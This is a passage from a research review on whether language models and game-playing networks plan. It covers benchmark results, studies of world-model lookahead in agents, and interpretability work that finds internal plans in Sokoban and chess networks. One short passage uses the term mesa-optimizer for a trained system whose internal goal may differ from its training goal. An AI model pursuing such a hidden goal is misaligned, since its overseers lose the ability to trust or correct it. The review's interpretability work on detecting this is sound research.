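Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also showed that disguising the names doesn't always hide the domain. The model regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (a floor-painting task), Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, and could then have used anything it had learned about them. It never identified the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, however. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in both groups, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from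 141 to 134 in the others. In Transport, it solved more tasks when the names were replaced with random strings, 34 instead of 30. The model had one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks may be chance.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) described 106 problems in ordinary English instead of PDDL. The descriptions did not spell out the preconditions and effects, so the model had to infer how the actions worked. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 of the problems by reasoning in writing, but none with more than 100 objects. Its best result was 97%, in a domain the researchers had invented, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings. It scored 60% in the Tower of Hanoi, which must have appeared many times in its training data. The domains differ in difficulty, but simple recall would not produce this pattern.

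DeepSeek v4 Flash did better when it didn't have to find the plan itself. Laule and colleagues had it write the PDDL files, with feedback from checking tools, and used a conventional planner to search for the plan. Together, the model and planner solved 95 of the 106 problems. Stronger models already exist, so DeepSeek v4 Flash's scores are best treated as a lower bound on what language models can do.

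### Succeeding with a recipe

A validator checks whether a plan works, not how the model found it. In one *PlanBench* example, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. GPT-4 put yellow on the table, put red on the table, and then placed orange on red. This six-action plan passed, but red already had nothing on top of it, so GPT-4 could have left it in place and used only four actions.

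GPT-4's plan fits a recipe that solves every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. The recipe takes at most four actions per block and never requires comparing options. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often used this recipe. A 400-block plan made this way involves very little planning in the sense of choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Keeping track of the blocks' positions is still an achievement.

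Recipes are harder to find in Sokoban, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one bad push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, and 14 when the names were disguised, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini solved fewer tasks here than in most other domains, but these solutions are probably better evidence of lookahead than its success with hundreds of blocks.

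### Finding the shortest plan

Asking for the shortest plan should make recipes less useful, since a recipe usually wastes moves. Finding a plan in Blocksworld is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds shortest plans. They started with Blocksworld problems that have at most one goal block in each tower and the lowest goal block already on the table. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

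$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2\,(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each goal block except the lowest takes two to put in place. In the simplest combined problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions.

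Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan for 16 of 33 problems that got larger in every respect at once, 9 of 43 with increasing numbers of goal blocks, and 13 of 48 with increasingly tall towers. Some of these plans were hundreds of steps long. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as networks of points and links, with no mention of blocks, and the model still found a shortest plan for 14 of the 33 problems in the first set. The comparison planners solved far fewer problems, but they had only 60 seconds for each one, so this isn't a fair test of what search can do.

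Most of these problems can also be solved by a simple procedure. Clearing whatever covers the goal blocks and then stacking them always gives the shortest plan. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning describe it doing this, listing the blocks above each goal block and removing them in turn. The reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens per step of the plan, which also suggests that Gemini was following a procedure rather than comparing many possible routes.

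In another set of 50 problems, Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing everything onto the table first was no longer the shortest method. Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 18, but only five were as short as possible, and the rest were usually about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. With eight towers, its plan took 110 steps, while LAMA, a planner that uses search, found one with 84. On larger problems, LAMA's plans became much longer than Gemini's, and on still larger ones it found none within its one-minute limit. Gemini seems to have had a good general method for problems of this kind that it did not adapt when a better one was available.

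### Changing rewards and connections

Another way to separate planning from recall is to change the task after the system has learned or described a solution. In PlanBench's version of this test, the model reads a plan and a description of carrying it out up to a point where the hand is holding a block. The prompt then places that block on top of a different block, and the model must produce a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases, compared with 34.3% on new problems.

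This is weaker evidence of replanning than it looks, because picking the misplaced block up again restores the situation before the accident, and the model can then follow the rest of the old plan, which is in the prompt. A better test would make the rest of the old plan unusable.

Psychologists' tests of this kind are stricter, because they change what a choice leads to. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted them for language models in *Evaluating cognitive maps in large language models with CogEval* (2023). A prompt might describe a building in which one door leads, through other rooms, to $10 and another to $50. The model is then told either that the first route now ends in $100, or that a room along the way now leads somewhere new. As in the maze, a system that has stored only where each door eventually leads can adjust to the new reward but not to the new connection.

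The subtitle of their paper, "No emergent planning", states their conclusion about the models of 2023. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites that paper and proposes dividing planning among several modules instead.

That verdict is now old, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved most of the Transport tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, even with random names. Those tasks also require finding routes through an unfamiliar network, but they don't change halfway through, so they don't test whether a model gives up a plan it has already made.

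A rat tested this way has formed its habit over many trials, but a language model reads the old and new rewards in the same prompt, so it may have no habit to overcome. A correct answer shows that the model can use the new information. To show that it can overrule a habit, the change would have to contradict something that training had made automatic.

### The two-step task

The two-step task is the two-room task that Akam and colleagues' agent passed by following learned rules. Researchers measure how much a person plans in it by comparing a purely model-free account of the person's choices with a hybrid that adds planning based on the known transitions. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses both as baselines.

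*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses this task in connection with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that any agent able to do the task needs a way to learn from reward, a way to evaluate first choices using a representation of the transitions, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome. Consistent with this, overloading people's working memory makes their choices look more habitual.

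But Akam and colleagues' agent made choices that look like planning without the second component, so that component isn't strictly necessary. Centaur raises a further problem, because a model that accurately predicts what people do will reproduce, through imitation alone, any signs of planning they show.

### Forcing a detour

A forced detour tests for a learned habit more directly, because it puts the system somewhere its usual choices would not have led. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues forced detours on networks trained to produce turn-by-turn driving directions in New York. The training routes were shortest routes, shortest routes with some noise, or random wandering through the streets.

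Without interference, every network gave valid directions to the destination at least 96% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Every step had the same fixed chance of being replaced, and the network had to continue from wherever the new turn led.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
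|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

An agent with a correct map would score 100% throughout. The network trained on shortest routes appeared to give almost perfect directions until it was forced off its usual paths, and then it soon failed. The network trained on wandering routes had presumably covered more streets, from more directions, so a detour was less likely to take it somewhere unlike its training data. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

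These were small, specialised networks that could not reason in writing, so their scores don't carry over to current language models, but the method does. An equivalent test for a coding agent would undo one of its edits or remove a tool halfway through a job, then check whether the agent works out a new route or continues with its original plan.

An agent may fail to find a detour because its map is wrong, even if it plans well with that map. Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to a faulty world model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a language model moving around a grid, GPT-OSS-20B, may miss its target while still choosing sensible moves given where its internal map places the walls and the goal. The researchers therefore decoded this map from the model's activations and judged the moves against both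 the decoded map and the real one.

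## Controlled experiments on whether imagined outcomes improve choices

An agent may choose badly because it predicts the wrong outcomes or because it uses its predictions poorly. Researchers can separate these problems by writing a predicted outcome beside each of the agent's options and checking whether it then chooses better. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not settle whether predictions improve choices, since an agent can have a world model without using it.

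### How lookahead agents work

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model both to propose actions and to serve as a world model, predicting the situation each action would lead to. A search program explored sequences of imagined steps, favouring those that had scored well but sometimes trying less explored ones. This system, RAP, solved 64% of Blocksworld problems that took two, four or six steps, while an ordinary chain of thought solved almost none. But RAP's software also listed the legal actions and gave credit for every part of the goal that an imagined arrangement satisfied, so prediction may account for only some of the improvement.

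Lookahead is especially useful on the web, where an agent may be unable to take back an order it has placed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that tries out actions in words first. Each step works like this:

1. A language model proposes several actions and discards any that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
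3. A language model rates each imagined result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if the action would be wrong.
4. The software averages the ratings for each action, carries out the best one and starts again from the real page that follows.

If an action $a$ receives $N$ ratings $v_1(a), \dots, v_N(a)$, the agent chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i(a), \qquad v_i(a) \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

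In one example, the agent compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box. Clicking "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, which would be the average of three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5.

With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites, while an agent that chose its actions directly completed 26. The difference could be partly due to chance, but WebDreamer also did better on two other benchmarks, where success rates rose from 17.6% to 23.6% and from 20.2% to 25.0%.

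Imagining two or three steps ahead worked less well than imagining one. The model tended to invent later actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option seemed promising and the ratings no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

### Why removing the simulation is a poor control

To check that simulation was responsible for the gain, Gu and colleagues removed it and had the model rate the actions alone. This agent did only slightly better than one that chose directly. This suggests that predictions matter, but removing a prediction also removes a sentence describing the action. A sentence about the action's purpose might have helped just as much without predicting anything.

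Results from another web agent also suggest that something other than prediction could explain gains in performance. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to pick the right action from ten. It succeeded 53% of the time, and 73% when it was shown the page that each action would really lead to. Yet on 200 complete tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini's own predictions succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for an agent that rated actions without predictions. Comparing agents with and without simulation cannot explain why true outcomes helped but the model's own predictions didn't.

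### Replacing predictions with placebos

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, addressed this problem with the equivalent of a placebo. They changed only the note beside each action in a WebDreamer-style agent playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. ALFWorld's rules are available in PDDL, so a conventional planner could compute the best action at each of 1,590 decisions.

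Every decision had four options: the planner's choice, two other possible actions, and one impossible action, such as taking a cup from a table that the agent had already left. A language model rated each action from 1 to 9, given the task $g$, the history $h_t$ and the note $n_k$ beside action $a_k$. Chen and Chen used the model's probability for each digit to calculate an expected rating:

$$s_k = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r \; p(r \mid g, h_t, a_k, n_k)$$

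The agent took the action with the highest rating. Its choice counted as correct if no other option would have let the agent finish in fewer steps.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and each model simulated and rated the actions itself. Without notes, the models chose correctly 67.7%, 85.3% and 85.3% of the time, compared with about 26% for random guessing. The table gives the change in percentage points from adding each kind of note.

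| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text, as long as the simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulation of a different option | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True observation for a different option | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
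| Outcome flipped between success and failure | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True observation, hiding newly seen objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |

The notes clearly affected the ratings, since true observations led to better choices and false ones to worse choices. But the models' own simulations made no measurable difference.

Without the placebo, self-simulations would have seemed to help in a variation of the experiment where Gemma-31B saw all four options together and named the best one. They raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 69.2%, but the placebo, which was generic text, raised it to 70.3%.

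### The garbagecan decision

In one of these decisions, Llama-8B has to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It is standing at "garbagecan 1", where it has just seen the CD. Without notes, it rates the best action, taking the CD, 7.34 and "go to garbagecan 1" 6.82. The second action is useless because the agent is already there, and the game would reply "Nothing happens."

Llama-8B's simulation instead describes the agent arriving at the garbage can and finding the CD. This raises the rating for going there to 7.47, above the rating for taking the CD. When the note gives the game's true reply, the rating for going there falls to 5.04.

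Llama-8B simulated 86% of impossible actions as if they would work. It was no better at telling possible actions from impossible ones when it rated them without notes, so it had no knowledge that a simulation could have added. However, simulations written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points and reduced its impossible choices from 20.7% to 12.5%. Imagined outcomes can therefore improve choices when they come from a model that knows more about the environment.

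The two larger models simulated only about a quarter of impossible actions as working. But even without notes, they chose an impossible action in 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions, so better predictions of which actions would work could correct few of their mistakes. When Chen and Chen used the real game to correct this part of the simulations, the larger models' accuracy rose by only 2.1 and 2.3 points.

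Much of the benefit of true observations came from facts that no model could have predicted, such as the contents of an unopened drawer. At the 572 decisions where the best move was to look somewhere new, true observations raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. Even an excellent world model therefore couldn't be expected to match the gain of 8 to 11 points across all decisions. A fairer target is the gain from true observations with newly seen objects hidden, which was about 2.5 points for the larger models and 7.2 for Llama-8B.

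The experiment measures only the effect of adding a written prediction. A model might already consider likely outcomes when it rates an action without one, in which case writing them down would add no new information. The results therefore don't show that the models choose without considering consequences.

### Why simulation helped over whole games

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps, in which self-simulation did help. At each step the model proposed its own actions, and the agent rated up to four of them. The table shows the percentage of games each agent won.

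| Method | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly, without rating options | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rating actions without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Self-simulation | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True observations | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen-27B's success rate rose from 81.3% when it rated actions alone to 90.3% when it also simulated their outcomes. Giving it the true observations instead helped about as much. But when Qwen-27B went somewhere new because it had imagined finding the object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time.

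Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations helped by restating what the model already knew or believed. Their evidence is that notes that only recalled earlier observations, and predicted nothing, gave 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained from self-simulation. For a move to shelf 4, for example, such a note repeated what the agent had last seen there or stated that it had not been there yet.

This could also explain why the simulations didn't help at single decisions. Half of those decisions came within the first three steps of a game, when the model had little history to search. Later in a game, the model has to search a long history to judge whether "go to shelf 4" is worthwhile, and a note puts the relevant information beside the action.

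In one game, Qwen-27B had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, and then searched the same shelves again until it ran out of steps. With self-simulation, it imagined a watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. It found nothing on the armchair, looked in several other places, found a watch in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps. There was also a watch on the dresser, but the agent never went there.

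Memory may not be the whole explanation, however. When the agent had no notes, a new location contained the needed object only 16% of the time, so the object was twice as likely to be in the places where it was imagined. The predictions were therefore useful even though they were usually wrong. When the researchers attached Qwen-27B's simulations to the wrong actions, the imagined objects were there only 17% of the time and success fell to 76.1%.

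The prompts also included at most the last ten steps of the game, so a recalled observation might have given the model information that was no longer in the prompt, as well as repeating what was still there. The share of the gain due to memory is also uncertain, because the full 9.0 points amount to only 12 games.

Gemma-31B's results are less encouraging for lookahead. The model did worse when it rated bare actions than when it acted directly. Self-simulation recovered most of that loss, reaching 76.9% compared with 77.6% for acting directly. Because self-simulation scored 6.0 points higher than rating bare actions, a study that compared only those two methods would have reported a gain.

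All these results come from one text game with fixed rules, and the agents looked only one step ahead. The models had 8 to 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Qwen-27B ran with its reasoning mode turned off. Llama-8B won too few games in a pilot run to be included in the full-game comparison. Results could differ with deeper lookahead or in less predictable environments such as the web.

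### How accurately language models simulate environments

Larger models don't necessarily make reliable simulators. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 actions in software environments such as a fund-management system. Each model received the complete current state, the action and the code that would carry it out, and had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data.

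The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97% of the time when an action changed nothing, but got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their accuracy on the unchanged cases may partly reflect a tendency to predict no change, since many models also did this when an action would change five or more items.

The low scores probably understate the models' ability. A prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed, including timestamps that nobody could predict without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Still, four of the models often predicted the reply correctly but got the stored data wrong, an error that would be hard for an agent to notice.

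Training can greatly improve prediction accuracy. In *EnvSimBench*, a specially trained model with 4 billion parameters predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. A review by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, reports that fine-tuned simulators can reach about 99% accuracy when predicting one step ahead in ALFWorld.

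Trained world models have also improved agents' choices. On the 200 tasks where GPT-4o-mini's own predictions gave no benefit, Chae and colleagues raised success to 22.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on interactions with the same websites. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million web interactions. With this model, WebDreamer completed 35.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 31.0% with the same model before training. These gains fit Chen and Chen's results, because a model trained on an environment can supply knowledge that the agent lacks.

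An agent can also get this knowledge by actually trying alternatives. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that tests small changes to a failed action on a copy of the original situation. For example, if a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly uses "> 18", the system tries ">= 18" and stores the correction for later tasks. These corrections raised average success across 12 benchmarks by 12.6 points.

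However, training an agent to predict may help for reasons other than better predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines agents whose training includes predicting their environment. Chen and Chen count it among the studies in which much of the benefit remained after researchers replaced the correct predictions with mismatched or meaningless ones.

### Which prediction errors matter

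More accurate predictions don't always lead to much more success. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a world model a memory of what had happened after earlier actions, along with rules learned from its mistakes. With these additions, Gemma-4-26B predicted 52.9% of observations in ALFWorld word for word, up from 3.6%. But the agent's task completion rate rose only from 23.9% to 24.6%, or to 26.1% when the agent saw only the world model's most confident predictions.

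GPT-5.4-mini benefited even less. Zhang and colleagues tested it with four kinds of world model in each of four settings, and in 13 of the 16 cases it succeeded less often than it did without a world model. Their own system with the confidence filter made no clear difference in any setting. They suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could already work out the effects of many actions from its general knowledge and the history of the task.

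Many prediction errors have no effect on the agent's choice. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described each state. Six were relevant to the task, including the positions of the agent and the key, and the rest described irrelevant things, such as objects that moved at random.

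The researchers added random errors to different parts of a perfect world model's predictions. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time when the errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, but only 37% of the time when they were mainly in the relevant ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called decision-relevant prediction error. For predictions over $H$ steps, it is the average of

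$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2$$

where $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of number $j$ at step $t$ and $s_{t,j}$ is its true value. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much a change in that number would affect the best result the agent could achieve, so irrelevant numbers have a weight of zero. Across 55 world models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error.

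The weights depend on the task. Errors in predicting one colour made no difference in the original task, where the colour meant nothing. In a second version, that colour showed which of two goals was safe, so the same errors became relevant to the decision. Errors in predicting the position of the agent or key did no harm until they were large enough to place it in the wrong square.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the planning program used only the six relevant numbers. A language model receives the whole prediction, and irrelevant details may worsen its choices. When Chae and colleagues trained their world model to predict the entire next page instead of only the changes, the success rate fell from 22.0% to 14.5%, but predicting a whole page is also harder, which may explain some of the drop.

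In ALFWorld, the relevant prediction was usually whether an action would work. Chen and Chen found that models chose better when their simulations predicted this correctly for more of the options, while correctly naming the objects that would appear made little or no difference. A world model used for choosing actions should therefore focus on how the actions' outcomes differ. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. Its descriptions had to distinguish the true result of an action from the pages that other actions would have led to, and using them to select actions improved task success.

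### Simulators offered as tools

In these experiments, software decided when to simulate and how to use the result, but Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the agent in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. The nine models they tested could interpret images and had a perfect simulator, a copy of the environment in which they could try an action without consequences. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles.

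Most models did not use the simulator much. GPT-5 used it at least once in 21% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%, though Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all. Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models, including Llama-4-Maverick, whose average fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

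Models that used the simulator often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Success was lower when models ran more simulations, although difficult tasks may have led them to simulate more. Qian and colleagues also found that models tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, and suggest comparing several possibilities instead. Chen and Chen's agent and WebDreamer make such comparisons automatically, which may be why true outcomes helped in ALFWorld but a perfect simulator usually didn't help in Qian and colleagues' study.

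Average success improved only for the two reasoning models in the test, GPT-5-mini (from 41% to 43%) and GPT-5 (from 47% to 48%). GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell from 74% to 71% when it had to find a location. Stronger reasoning may help a model use a simulator well, but average gains of one or two percentage points are weak evidence for this.

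## Internal plans in networks trained to play games

WebDreamer and similar agents write their predictions as text. A network can also look ahead in its activations alone, and researchers have studied this most closely in fairly small networks that play games. Because the rules of a game are known, ordinary software can work out the best moves, so researchers know what a good plan looks like before they search a network for one. These networks also write no reasoning, so any planning they do must be internal.

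### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Each level has four boxes to push onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one move to the next, and it runs the same three layers three times before every move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

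Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One of their signs was whether the agent makes good use of extra time, which would not help a system that only looks up stored values. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

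Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network again and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which can make the rest of a level unsolvable.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles seem to give it extra time to compute. Most of them start in the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the researchers made the agent wait six steps first. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

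### Reading the plan and changing it

These findings suggest planning but don't show what the network computes while it waits. Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the activations of a similar network. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never".

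The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, and a probe used only the 32 numbers for one square at one layer. The probe had 160 adjustable weights and was too simple to solve Sokoban by itself, but it did far better than a probe given only the board. When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was occasionally missing.

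Bush and colleagues then found that the network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, for several boxes at once. In some levels, it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when probes could first decode its plans well.

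To test whether the plan controlled the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally took the short one. They steered it by changing the activations $g_{x,y}$ at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the direction a probe had learned to associate with answer $k$. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for an answer such as "down" at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

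| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, though results varied widely between sets. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent. But the probes' directions did much better, and afterwards the decoded plan also showed the long route. The agent carried out a worse plan because the researchers had written it into the agent's activations.

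Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand, and most of the boxes in them were easy to place. Taufeeque and colleagues instead used difficult standard levels and tried to change single moves. The box probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Steering with it produced the intended push 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when any of the three alternative directions counted and pushes that would obviously trap a box were excluded. Steering with the agent probe worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% under the looser criteria.

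This weak result for the agent's own path seems to contradict the success rates above 90% in the handmade levels. A later study of the network's mechanism suggests that the representation of this path affects the agent's moves only when the agent is not pushing a box. This may explain the higher success rates, because the agent in the handmade levels had to walk to another part of the board.

### How the network extends and prunes its plan

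That later study is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It traced the plan to particular "channels" in the network's memory, each a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. The network's weights build routes out of these numbers in four stages:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes.
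2. Others extend each route by a square or so at a time. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into them and erase it.
4. Where two routes would take a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested this account by clearing what the channels remembered from the previous step. Clearing the 59 channels that held routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Clearing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible for the fourth stage left both routes active. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks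 they trained from different random starting points.

The second stage is part of a world model, because the weights encode where a box will be after a push. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next state of the board. The third and fourth stages are the best evidence that it also evaluates its plans, which word-level studies of language models usually don't test. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none, so they tentatively concluded that the network did not search by comparing plans. The 2025 study found that the network does compare plans, but in a much simpler way than adding up the reward each route would bring.

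The numbers don't depend on a route's length, although training penalised every step. The network usually prefers shorter routes only because they are complete sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a "mesa-optimizer", an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The concern is that such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The difference is harmless in this case, and the researchers found it by examining the weights.

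### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a much stronger player, and its design is closer to a language model's. Its network is a transformer, like most language models, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens. The full chess engine combines this network with a conventional search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied what the network does in one forward pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and even without search it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

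The experiments used chess puzzles with one winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Counting each player's turn as a move, the rook move is the third. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have information about h4 before any piece has moved there.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, where Leela preferred a different move. They chose alterations that made little difference to a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would not pick them up. Then they patched in the activations from the altered board, one square at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

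$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the activations for the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

They also found a path by which this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often links the third move's destination to the first's. Setting the single number for this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, although the network computes about 1.5 million such numbers. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. For instance, when the third move was a rook move,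 the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads that matched the piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from its new square.

A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

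Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. Their results therefore show that Leela can look ahead in sharp positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela was trained to match the moves of an engine that did search, so its training data came from lookahead even though nobody built lookahead into the network.

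### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move their accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were roughly equally good and Leela gave them similar probabilities. Disturbing the square for the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. One would expect this if the network compares where its options lead.

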